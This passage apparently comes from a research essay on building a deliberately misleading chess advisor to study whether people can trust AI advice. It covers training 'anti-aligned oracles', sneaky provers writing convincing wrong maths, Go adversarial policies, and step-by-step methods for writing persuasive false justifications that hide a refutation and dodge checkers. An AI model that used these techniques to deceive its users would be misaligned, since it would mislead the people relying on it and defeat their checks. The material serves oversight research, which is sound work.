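Several differences could explain why the chess players were so much more stubborn. They had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which Bouacida and colleagues note can anchor people to their first thought. They were also skilled at the task, and Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, found that expertise lowers trust in an AI system that supports decisions. The chess players' advisers were human, though, and chess players treat engine analysis as the gold standard. They would probably accept an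 engine's recommendation more readily than a stranger's, at least until they learn that the engine may be hostile.

No published study appears to measure how often chess players accept a losing move that an engine recommends. In the experiment that Knowledge at Wharton describes, the engine's moves were always good. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* examines how trust in an AI partner develops during a game, but one partner names a piece and the other decides where it goes, so neither receives a complete move that they can refuse.

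Measuring acceptance isn't difficult. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts it only among people who disagreed with the advice at first, and separately for right and wrong advice. An experimenter can identify those people by asking each player for a move before showing the recommendation. To avoid anchoring the players, the experimenter can instead compare an advised group with an unadvised one. If 20 percent of the unadvised group plays the losing move and 64 percent of the advised group does, the advice has raised the share by 44 points out of a possible 80, so the acceptance rate is 55 percent. As a related check, Miller and colleagues proposed tracking whether the advice changes the advisee's move and comparing this with how hopeless the advisee thinks their position is.

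### Weighing acceptance against harm

The most damaging move is seldom the most acceptable one, so the designer has to combine the two:

expected damage = acceptance rate × (expected score of the advisee's own move − expected score of the recommended move)

Both scores are for play against the actual opponent. The comparison is with the move the advisee would have played without advice, because an amateur who would have missed the best move anyway loses nothing by missing it because of bad advice.

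A human move model supplies the advisee's own score as an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players at this level choose a move worth 0.65 half of the time, a move worth 0.50 in 30 percent of cases and a hidden loser worth 0.38 in the remaining 20 percent. Their average is 0.55. Here are three moves that an advisor could recommend in the same position:

| Recommended move | Expected score | Acceptance rate | Expected damage |
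|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best move | 0.60 | 80% | −0.04 |
| Hidden loser | 0.38 | 55% | 0.09 |
| Crude blunder | 0.08 | 8% | 0.04 |

An advisor that always recommended the engine's second choice would often help the advisee, because that move is worse than the engine's first choice but better than what the advisee would have played. The crude blunder does nearly three times as much damage as the hidden losing move when someone plays it, but almost nobody plays it.

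The average of 0.55 includes the players who would have chosen the hidden loser without any advice. The rule is still correct as long as the acceptance rate excludes them, which is another reason to count only people who start with a different move. Using the 64 percent of advised players who end up playing the hidden loser would give a damage estimate of 0.11 instead of 0.09. The error is much larger for a mistake that most people make anyway, because the estimate would include harm that the advisor didn't cause.

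The rule covers a single recommendation and assumes that an advisee who rejects it plays the move they would have played without it. It ignores the trust an advisor loses when a blunder is rejected, so it overstates the value of crude blunders. It also treats the acceptance rate as fixed, although an advisor that argues for its move may be able to raise it.

### Whether the opponent finds the refutation

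The hidden loser's score of 0.38 depends on the opponent. Suppose the move also wins a pawn, so the advisee's expected score is 0.65 if the opponent misses the refutation and 0.20 if the opponent finds it. An opponent who finds it 60 percent of the time gives the 0.38 in the table. A different opponent also changes the advisee's average score without advice, because a fifth of players would choose the hidden loser on their own. If the other moves' scores stay the same, then against an opponent who always finds the refutation, the hidden loser scores 0.20, the advisee's average falls to 0.515 and the expected damage rises to 0.17. Against an opponent who finds it 30 percent of the time, the damage is only 0.03, slightly less than the crude blunder's 0.04. If the opponent finds it less than about one time in eight, the hidden loser helps the advisee.

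Human move models are more suitable for predicting the opponent's moves than the advisee's, because they predict moves made without advice and the opponent gets none. The designer sets the model to the opponent's rating, enters the position after the losing move and adds up the probabilities of the replies that refute it. If the refutation takes several accurate moves, the designer multiplies their probabilities. An opponent who has an 80 percent chance of finding each of three moves will find all three about half the time.

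Alternatively, a model can estimate the result of the game directly. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that positions an engine rates as equal can give lopsided results between people, so converting an engine's evaluation into an expected score isn't enough. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues trained a network on 256 million positions to predict both the next human move and the final result when players of a given rating play on. They used it for honest advice, recommending the move with the best predicted result instead of Stockfish's choice. In simulated games with a single recommendation, this beat Stockfish's advice by more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800, but by only about 0.3 points at 2400. A misleading advisor could use the same network to find moves with low predicted results.

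Their experiment with people shows the risk of relying on such predictions. They selected 100 positions in which the network predicted that its move would beat Stockfish's by at least 20 percentage points. Twenty players then played 600 games, each starting after a human move, Stockfish's move or the network's move. The actual difference was more than 35 points for the weakest players, but there was no difference for the strongest. Positions chosen for an extreme prediction will include many in which the prediction is wrong, and a designer who picks the losing move with the highest calculated damage is selecting in the same way.

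The players in that study started with the recommended move already on the board, so the acceptance rate was 100 percent. In a real game, people may also play worse after taking advice. Knowledge at Wharton reports that players who had been shown the best move made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. If bad advice has the same effect, an advisee who accepted the hidden loser would score less than 0.38, and the rule would understate the damage.

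Acceptance is the least certain number in the calculation. If the acceptance rate is 15 percent, as it was among the stronger chess players with an unidentified adviser, the hidden losing move does 0.03 of damage. At 80 percent, the rate in the ChatGPT experiment, it does 0.14. A pilot study could narrow this range by showing the candidate moves to players of the right strength, but it would have to be fairly large. With 30 players per move, a measured rate of 55 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points, and 100 players would reduce that to about 10.

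## Can a misleading advisor be trained instead of assembled from rules?

An advisor assembled from rules can mislead only in ways its designer thought of. The designer chose the thresholds in the filter for plausible losing moves, and the filter evaluates each recommendation separately. Training could remove both limits. A program rewarded whenever the advisee loses may learn by trial and error which mistakes people overlook and how much good advice to give before misleading them.

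### Four programs learning together

Miller and colleagues wanted to train their advisors the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Their scheme needs four programs: an advisee, an opponent, an honest advisor called the friendly oracle, and a misleading advisor called the anti-aligned oracle. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only by exchanging messages.

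Each training game randomly assigns the advisee either the honest or the misleading advisor, without revealing which. Both advisors have more computing power than the advisee, so they play much better chess. Before each of the advisee's moves, the advisor sends one or more suggestions, with or without justifications. The advisee then chooses a move, and the opponent replies. The honest advisor is rewarded if the advisee wins, and the misleading advisor if the advisee loses. Over millions of games, the advisors learn what to send, while the advisee learns which suggestions to trust.

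The opponent learns only by playing against itself, so its games against the advisee don't change it. Miller and colleagues give two reasons for keeping it unaware of the advisors. If it knew about them, the advisors would have to account for its reaction, which would make the strategy much more complicated. The setup would also be a poor model of how people are likely to use a powerful oracle at first. They would probably ask it about the natural world, such as how to cure cancer, rather than how to beat a rival who knows they have an oracle.

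The advisee and the opponent should be equally strong, so that any effect of the advice shows up in the results. A designer could train one chess program, copy it, and train one of the copies further to handle advisors. But the extra training would probably also change how that copy plays chess. Miller and colleagues would therefore test the two against each other without advisors and adjust their computing power until they were equally strong.

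The experimenter tests whether the advisee follows the advice by making it choose a move before it sees the message. The advisee can then only keep that move or switch to one that the advisor proposed. Without this restriction, it might use the message as a hint and play a third move, and nobody could tell how much the advice had contributed.

The main result would be the probability of honesty below which the advisee ignores its advisor altogether. Miller and colleagues would find a threshold of 40 percent more worrying than one of 20 percent, because with a higher threshold people would need more confidence in an oracle before they could use it.

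However, the training method could produce a high threshold by itself. If the advisee ignores every message, neither advisor gains by changing what it sends, and if the messages carry no information, the advisee loses nothing by ignoring them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and the programs could get stuck in it even if useful advice were possible. A designer could reduce the risk by starting with advisors that already recommend sensible moves and an advisee that tends to follow them.

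The honest advisor and the advisee might also develop a private code, such as an odd suggestion on the first move that works as a password. The misleading advisor would copy the password unless doing so hurt its own goal too much. Miller and colleagues illustrate this condition with a game about choosing doors. Any code that survived would be specific to these programs, so a human advisee wouldn't know it.

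People would become the advisees only after this training, because they can't play millions of games. Miller and colleagues recognised that self-play wouldn't teach an advisor which positions people find difficult. They suggested adding games against people or records of human games, and letting the advisors keep learning once they had human advisees. A designer today could use a model that predicts human moves as the simulated advisee from the start.

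No published version of the four-program scheme appears to exist.

### Leela's odds bots

The nearest working example in chess is a group of Lichess bots that give odds, meaning they start the game without a knight, a rook or a queen. They run on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the AlphaZero approach. An ordinary engine gives odds badly because it chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, so it gives little weight to where a person is most likely to go wrong.

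A setting called contempt changes this. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position, assuming equally strong players. Contempt is a rating advantage that the engine assumes it has over its opponent, which it uses to shift those chances in its own favour. The shift is larger in unsettled positions, where a stronger player has more opportunities to outplay a weaker one, than in simple positions where the result is almost certain.

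Suppose, with invented numbers, that Leela is a knight down and can either exchange queens or retreat a piece. Against an equal opponent, the exchange has an expected score of 0.20 and the retreat 0.15. Contempt raises the exchange's score only to 0.30, because the opponent then has few ways to go wrong, but it raises the retreat's score to 0.45, because the position stays complicated. Leela therefore retreats, although the exchange is the better move against perfect play.

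*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess blog post, describes how Leela plays when it gives odds. In one position, Leela retreats a knight to avoid a trade, even though this makes its position objectively worse. It also chooses pawn structures that few people have experience with. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random can't be exploited. Someone who expects rock and always plays paper may win more often, but will lose if the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

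*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024), by a contributor who posts as Naphthalin, lists a contempt of 450 for the knight-odds bot. With equal material, a player rated 450 points above their opponent averages a score of about 0.93 per game. Contempt is a setting on a trained engine, so a designer can make the engine exploit human weakness without any new training. Players online describe a later queen-odds version as trained against a model of strong human players, which would be closer to what Miller and colleagues had in mind.

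*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the bots' impressive results in three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Bullet games are even faster than blitz, giving each player only a minute or two.

| Piece that Leela gave up | Time control | Nakamura's result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Lost 2–14 |
| Rook | Blitz, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
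| Queen | Bullet | Drawn |

Nakamura won two of the fourteen rook-odds games, drew five and lost seven. He had expected the larger handicap to make more difference. The bot ran on better hardware in the rook match than in the knight match, though Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped improve the bots, thinks this mattered only a little.

The short time controls helped Leela. Naphthalin estimates that the knight-odds bot plays at a FIDE rating of about 2700 in blitz but 2630 in rapid games, where each player has at least five minutes plus five seconds per move. In about 180 bullet games against players with an average Lichess rating of 2560, it won 178 and drew the other two. Extra time helps the player with the extra piece more than it helps Leela, so an advisee who can think about a recommendation for several minutes should be harder to fool than these scores suggest.

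An opponent can also exploit a bot that plays for complications. In a reply to Kaufman, Pablo Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was 2082, reported drawing five of 14 games against the rook-odds bot and losing the other nine. Nakamura also drew five. In two of the draws Restrepo posted, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves, while the bot failed to break through. An advisee could try something similar by accepting only recommendations that simplify the position.

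These bots exploit an opponent rather than persuade an advisee. Nakamura knew Leela was his opponent, and he chose all his own moves. Leela only had to reach positions where some of his choices would be bad. A misleading advisor has to get a person to accept a particular bad move. The designer could still use contempt to choose recommendations. If Leela analysed from the opponent's side, contempt would favour nearly sound moves that leave the advisee with difficult choices later.

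### Models trained to write convincing wrong solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained language models to do something closer to persuasion. They wanted the models to explain their answers in a way that people could check. They used school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

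The prover was instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it was instructed to include a subtle flaw that would change the answer and to keep the solution otherwise as coherent as possible.

Training went in rounds. At the start of each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples that included the provers' output from earlier rounds. They then trained a prover against that verifier. Let *V′* be a solution's verifier score minus the average score for the batch. In the sneaky role, the reward was

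- *V′* for a wrong solution with an above-average score
- −*V′* for a correct solution with an above-average score
- −1 for any solution with an average or below-average score.

A wrong solution that failed to convince the verifier earned only a penalty. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put wrongness first and counted the verifier's score only if the solution was wrong. The prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slower to make them convincing. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. A chess advisee could do the same if a misleading advisor had recognisable habits, such as always recommending attacks.

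The sneaky prover's errors changed during training. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated about the seller's relatives. A later one, about the cost of painting an apartment, correctly added the areas to get 1,150 square feet but then divided by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. This raised the number of gallons from three to four and each person's share from $75 to $100. The rest of the calculation was correct given that error. Another solution from the same stage made a more obvious mistake, giving November 11 days.

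Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the wrong solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still scored very low. This suggests that training confined the error to a smaller part of the solution and made the rest sounder. Similarly, a plausible losing move has several good reasons to support it and one reply that refutes it.

The evidence that these solutions also fooled people is weak. Ten people judged them with a limit of one minute each, and their accuracy fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues call the data potentially flawed. The time limit also created much of the gap in ability, since most adults can check school maths given enough time, whereas extra time doesn't remove an engine's advantage over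 an amateur.

A prover could become misleading without being instructed to be wrong. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded provers only for convincing the verifier, accuracy often fell below 20 percent before they stopped the training. Rewarding an honest chess advisor only for getting its moves accepted might therefore make it misleading.

In the later chess experiments by Le Mercier and colleagues, the imposter also did more damage when it used refined strategies, but it too worked against other language models.

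### Tricks that work on only one target

A misleading advisor trained against a simulated advisee may learn tricks that work only on that simulation. Something like this happened to Kirchner and colleagues when they used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. In one problem, the task was to find the age of a girl's father, which was 45. The prover wrote a long string of empty phrases about defining useful concepts and notations, then gave the answer as 385 dollars. The verifier presumably gave this kind of writing a good score, but no person would accept it.

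The best-known example comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones to control territory and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their adversary started with a randomly initialised network and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers made the target stronger as the adversary improved.

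The first adversary trained against KataGo won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After a hand-written rule blocked that trick, a second adversary learned a better one, getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

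This adversary won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo used ten million steps per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The same adversary lost two games to Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. It had beaten KataGo, a program that could beat top professionals, by learning how KataGo goes wrong rather than how to play Go well.

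It also did poorly against two superhuman programs similar to KataGo, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Different versions of KataGo also had different weaknesses. An adversary trained against an early version did badly against later ones, and vice versa.

However, the weakness was more widespread than these results suggest. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the ring himself. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a public Go server and also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps per move. The adversary probably did worse against Leela Zero partly because it kept predicting KataGo's replies, whereas Pelrine could adapt to what he saw. Similarly, even if a trained chess advisor fooled few people directly, a designer might be able to study its successful deceptions and turn the general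 pattern into a rule.

The novice's two wins are limited evidence about human advisees. The adversary modeled him as a version of KataGo with almost no search, so it planned for the wrong opponent. Wang and colleagues predict that it would have lost even with an accurate model of him, because its tricks transferred so poorly between versions of KataGo, but they didn't test this. KataGo also learned from games against itself, so nothing in the adversary's training reflected how people play. A chess advisor's designer would use a simulated advisee trained on millions of human games. The Go result shows that success against a simulation is weak evidence of success against people, but it doesn't show that a deceiver trained on a good model of people would fail.

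Some evidence suggests that training against a model can carry over to people. Kirchner and colleagues ran a small pilot on sneaky solutions and a better experiment on helpful ones, in which 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. People's accuracy in the better experiment improved over the training rounds, although the prover's reward depended on correct answers and a small verifier's scores, not on human judgments. In chess, Kaufman reports that Leela's odds bots do about equally well against a human rated 2500 and a human-imitating bot of the same strength. He gives no figures, but the comparison suggests that human-imitating bots share many of the human weaknesses that Leela exploits.

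The starting point may explain part of the difference between these cases. The provers started as language models trained on human writing, and their further training penalised them for straying too far from that style. The Go adversary started from random play, with no penalty for moves a person would find absurd. A designer could therefore start a chess advisor from a strong engine or a model of human moves, and penalise recommendations that no sensible player would make.

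This wouldn't determine how the simulated advisee responds to advice. Human move models learn from games without advisors, so the designer has to invent a rule for when the advisee accepts a recommendation. If the rule is to accept any move that a shallow search scores within 0.05 of the advisee's own choice, the advisor will learn to find losing moves just inside that limit. It will fool the simulation almost every time, but its success with people will depend on whether they follow a similar rule.

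### Fitting the advisor to a new target

Retraining an existing adversary against a new target often takes less computing power than training one from scratch. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, KataGo's developers added positions from it to their training, and the new versions learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained that adversary further against a defended version, raising its win rate from 0 to 92 percent (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The further training took only 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence, and the adversary still won by capturing a ring of stones.

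They also trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo nearly always beat the earlier adversaries when it had a moderate amount of search. But a new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81 percent of its games against the final version at 512 search steps per move. Training this adversary took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its target.

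The result matters for the threshold that Miller and colleagues hoped to measure. An advisee might learn to use advice safely when 20 percent of its advisors are honest, but only because it has learned the habits of one misleading advisor. The experimenter should freeze the trained advisee, train a new misleading advisor against it, and measure the threshold again. If the advisee now does better at 20 percent by ignoring all advice, the first threshold was too low.

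Refitting an advisor to people would be much harder. KataGo can play for as long as the training requires without getting tired or suspicious. A hundred volunteers playing twenty games each would provide only 2,000 games, and they would change their behaviour as they learned what the advisor was doing. Human games are probably better suited to choosing between a few advisors than to training one from scratch.

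An easier check than a trial with people is to train the advisor against one model of human moves and test it against another that works differently. If the deception fails on the second model, there is little point in testing it on people. Even if it succeeds, it may depend on an error that both models share, since they learned from similar games.

A designer can also combine training with the engine's filter. The filter supplies a short list of plausible losing moves and sound moves, and the advisor learns which one to recommend and when. This prevents the advisor from learning to send nonsense that only a simulated advisee would accept, and the designer knows the engine's evaluation of every recommendation. But the advisor can't recommend losing moves that the filter misses, such as the slow positional mistakes that depth swing doesn't detect.

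## How is a convincing justification written for a losing move?

An advisee who knows the advisor may be hostile will usually want a reason before playing the suggested move, but an engine outputs only moves and numbers. Zane barred engines from the Deception Chess games because advisors can't explain reasoning that Stockfish has done for them.

Either a person or a language model can use the engine's output to write an argument for the losing move. A person has a better sense of what other people will believe, but must understand the refutation before hiding it, and can't do that for hundreds of positions. A language model can write the argument in seconds, but it may misdescribe the board.

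### From engine output to an argument

The search for losing moves already supplies the move and its refutation, but either writer needs more. The designer also saves the opponent's weaker replies to the losing move, and the replies to the best move that look threatening but are harmless. A simple chess program can add facts about the board, such as which pieces a move attacks, and the writer chooses which of this material to show.

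Suppose the misleading advisor has to defend 4. Nxe5, White's mistake in a well-known opening trap. The game begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nd4. Black's knight no longer protects the pawn on e5, so White can take it, but 4… Qg5 then attacks both the white knight and the pawn on g2. Even with the best defence, White loses a knight or bishop for two pawns. White should exchange knights instead with 4. Nxd4.

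A justification can stop a line before the refutation. For example, the advisor might write, "If Black plays 4… Qg5, then 5. Nxf7 attacks the queen and a rook at the same time." That is true, but the game continues 5… Qxg2 6. Rf1 Qxe4+ 7. Be2 Nf3#. To find a stopping point, the designer counts material or runs a shallow search after each move, and cuts the line where the advisee still seems to be ahead.

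The justification can also assume a weak reply from the opponent, as in "Black has to protect f7, and after 4… Ne6 White is simply a pawn ahead." White would be a pawn ahead after 4… Ne6, but Black does not have to protect f7. A human move model is useful here, because the most convincing weak reply is the one the advisee would have played as Black.

A justification can cite a true principle instead of analysing the position. Beginners learn that f7 is the weakest point in Black's starting position because only the king protects it, and 4. Nxe5 attacks f7 with a second piece. The move follows the principle, but the position depends on what happens on g2.

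Finally, the advisor can invent a danger in the better move. It might say, "After 4. Nxd4 exd4, Black's pawn keeps your other knight off c3 and will cramp you for the rest of the game." The pawn does control c3, but White can castle and then attack it by moving a pawn to c3, so the cramp doesn't last.

Nearly everything in these arguments is true, so an advisee who checks them sentence by sentence will find little wrong. Most of the deception is in what the writer left out. To find it, the advisee has to ask what happens after the line ends, or what happens if Black replies differently.

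The writer should therefore prepare for questions. A human move model can list the replies the advisee is likely to ask about, and the engine shows which are harmless. The misleading advisor can gain some trust by answering questions about the harmless replies honestly, and it only has to lie if the advisee asks about the refutation.

### The open debate: h3 or h4

Willis wrote both sides of two debates in *AI debate*, one of which used most of these methods on a real reader. In this open debate, readers could question two imaginary advisors, AI C and AI D. White had a pawn on g4 that Black's pawn on f5 could capture. AI C, the honest advisor, recommended protecting it with h3. AI D recommended h4, to prepare an attack on Black's king with g5. The evaluation was about +2 for White after h3 and −2 after h4. By the Lichess formula, playing h4 instead of h3 lowers White's expected score from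 0.68 to 0.32.

The refutation of h4 begins with the obvious capture, 1… fxg4, so AI D couldn't count on the reader overlooking it. AI D raised it first and presented it as an opportunity for White. White would check with the bishop on h7 and the knight on g6, and after some captures would be "up the exchange", meaning White would have a rook for a bishop or knight. The material count was right, but AI D stopped there without mentioning that Black stands better in the resulting position.

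AI D also invented a danger in playing h3. Black would supposedly answer with …Ne4, closing the diagonal of White's bishop, and then play …g5 to reach an equal position.

The reader who took up the challenge reported a strength of about 1450 on Chess.com. They asked AI D about two other replies to h4, …Ne4 and …Qxh4, and got detailed answers. They also used AI C, the honest advisor, to check positions that could arise after h4 and …Ne4. AI C truthfully told them that White was doing well in one of these, which made the losing move look safer.

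The reader chose h4, with about 75 percent confidence that AI D was the honest one. Afterwards they wrote that they had believed AI D's claim that 1… fxg4 didn't work for Black and never questioned it. They had seen that White would win material. Even after following the line for six moves with Stockfish, they couldn't see why Black was winning.

They should have asked AI C, "After h4 fxg4, White wins the exchange, but who stands better?" AI C had come close to answering this already. At one point the reader had bluffed, telling both advisors that they trusted neither and would play Kh1 or g5. In reply, AI C showed the same checks and captures after Kh1. It said that they won material but left Black slightly better, because the pawns blocked the position and White's rooks would struggle to find anything to do. The reader didn't apply this to h4. (Both moves in the bluff kept the game equal,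 so carrying it out would have been better than taking AI D's advice.)

AI D's own answers contained another clue. When the reader asked about h4 and …Ne4, AI D said that White should take the knight with the bishop, which would leave Black with a bad bishop against an excellent knight. When the reader asked about h3 and …Ne4, it didn't mention this capture. The reader could have asked why White can't take the knight there too. According to Willis, White can, and all the endings that follow are winning.

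Willis thought that asking AI C about either point would have revealed the disagreement, but that the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. That decision is hard for a player who, even with the engine's help, can't see why Black is winning.

This result comes from one reader and one position. The reader thought they had been overconfident, but one mistake at 75 percent confidence doesn't show that, since a well-calibrated reader would be wrong a quarter of the time at that level. The result does suggest that a losing move with an obvious refutation can still convince a reader if the justification addresses the refutation first. The filter for plausible losing moves assumes that a quiet refutation is harder to see than a capture, which is probably true when the move is presented without an argument. With an argument, the designer may be able to use some moves that the filter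 would reject.

### The fixed debate: two moves too close in strength

In the fixed debate, readers saw finished arguments and couldn't ask questions. AI A recommended …Qc5 for Black, and AI B recommended exchanging queens with …Qxb5. Willis later confirmed that …Qc5 was stronger, but …Qxb5 also left Black with the better position. A reader who chose …Qxb5 might have been misled by AI B's argument or might have just liked a good move. Willis accepted that he should have picked moves that differed more in strength.

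Three of the five readers who gave a preference chose …Qxb5, including the strongest, who had a US federation rating of 2100. Their comments show how an honest justification can fail. AI A defended …Qc5 with a line of nineteen single moves. The 1450-rated reader had been leaning towards AI A, but couldn't check this line, grew suspicious and switched to AI B. The strongest reader found it strange that neither advisor had considered White recapturing with the knight after …Qxb5. Willis had left that out only to keep the text short.

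One reader guessed correctly without relying on the arguments. The queen exchange felt like a move a person would choose, so the reader concluded that …Qc5 was probably an improvement found by a computer. An experimenter can remove this clue by including positions in which the honest advisor's move is the natural one and the misleading advisor's move looks like an engine's.

Willis also found it hard to write for both sides. Some of AI A's mistaken criticism of …Qxb5 was what he really thought. When the reader bluffed, Willis suspected the bluff and couldn't help making both AIs suspect it too. Using a separate writer for each AI would solve the problem with bluffs, but avoiding the mistaken criticism would take a stronger player or closer use of the engine.

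### How well language models play and explain chess

A language model can write any number of justifications, but an amateur can easily spot some of its mistakes. If it writes that the queen attacks a bishop when there is a pawn in between, the advisee can see the error on the board.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave language models 325 positions, each with a move, and asked them to explain the move to an intermediate player. Some models could use tools that looked up pieces and attacks, checked whether moves were legal and ran Stockfish. GPT-5.4 then split each explanation into small statements and checked them with the same kind of tools. In the table, a model scores high for spotting bad moves only if it criticises most of the bad moves and few of the good ones.

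| Model | False statements, no tools | False statements, with tools | Spotting bad moves, no tools (0–100) | Spotting bad moves, with tools (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 22.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 22.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 23.3 | 64.3 |

The scores for spotting bad moves matter most for a misleading advisor. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, close to the true total of 41, but judging by its score, it caught only about 5 of those 41. It explained the other 36 without criticising them, although nobody had asked it to deceive. A designer may therefore not need to tell a language model to lie, because a model asked to explain a losing move will usually write a sincere justification.

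The tools reduce false statements but also let the model see that the move is bad. I think the best arrangement would let the model look up pieces, attacks and legal moves, and give it a line that stops before the refutation, but hide Stockfish's evaluation. Hebbar and colleagues didn't test this combination, so nobody knows how many false statements would remain.

Even with all the tools, the models made too many mistakes for a designer to use their text unchecked. Hebbar and colleagues also grouped the small statements into larger claims and counted a claim as correct only if every part was correct. GPT-5.4 with tools got 59 percent of these larger claims right. Without tools, the leading models rarely put a piece on the wrong square but lost track of the board in longer lines. With tools, most of the remaining errors were about whether a tactical idea works.

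These errors wouldn't necessarily expose the misleading advisor. If the same model writes for both advisors, the honest one will make similar errors, and the advisee will learn to distrust both. The experimenter should still compare how often each advisor makes false statements that the advisee could check. If the misleading advisor makes more of them, advisees can identify it by counting mistakes.

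A program can do some of the checking. Of 29 claims that four human players all confidently marked as false, the study's checker missed 21 percent with tools and 48 percent without them. A language model that grades the whole text is much less reliable. An older grader of this kind gave high marks for relevance to 40 percent of the explanations in which at least half the statements were false. No checker of this type tests purely strategic claims, such as "White has lasting pressure", so a writer who wants the deception to go undetected will put it in those claims.

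Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, used chess engine output to control what their language model wrote. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, found that an engine's numbers weren't enough to prevent wrong comments. They measured how strongly a chess network's internal representation of the position expressed various chess concepts before and after a move, then told the language model to write about the concepts that had changed.

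A misleading advisor could use this method selectively. A losing move often improves one thing, such as White's control of space, while worsening another, such as the safety of White's king. If the designer tells the model only about the improvements, the model will write a justification based on true principles that don't decide the position.

How well the models play is a separate question. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (December 2025) tests them on 100 new positions, each with a single best move that a weakened version of Stockfish had missed. At publication, the best model solved fewer than 40 percent. Five people tried 20 puzzles each, and the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75 percent right. A player rated 1700 got 47 percent.

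Models have improved since then. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) estimated Lichess ratings from 32 games per model against engines. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol 2071, compared with a typical grandmaster's 2730. Each avoided a serious mistake on the first move in about 82 percent of 1,000 Lichess puzzles. This percentage isn't comparable with Epoch's result, because the scoring is more lenient and Lichess puzzles are public.

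Bhaskar and colleagues also built their own model, QUEEN, which reached 2697 at a tiny fraction of the size. They connected Leela's network to a small language model and trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on the g-file. They then improved QUEEN's explanations over seven rounds of training. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions after several promising moves, and a second language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. They used Stockfish to discard merged explanations whose lines had got worse, then trained QUEEN on the rest.

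QUEEN was the strongest player, but its explanations scored lowest for using chess concepts correctly. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.6-Sol gave QUEEN 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. It may have graded itself generously, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that QUEEN has this weakness. When QUEEN wrongly reports a fork or a pin, the merging step can pass the error on to the next round.

For a misleading advisor, writing well matters more than playing well, since the engine already supplies the moves. QUEEN would need changes to suit the task, because its training removes the kind of line the advisor needs to defend. A general model given a good set of facts about the position seems more practical, even though it would be weaker than a grandmaster, because almost all advisees are weaker than grandmasters too.

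### How reasons affect the reader

An irrelevant explanation can change which move a reader chooses, at least when the reader is a language model. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move in 50 endgame puzzles. It put the right move among its top three in 42 percent of the puzzles when given only the position, but in 26 percent after reading a short explanation taken from a different puzzle. A longer explanation, full of calculation, lowered the figure from 40 to 22 percent.

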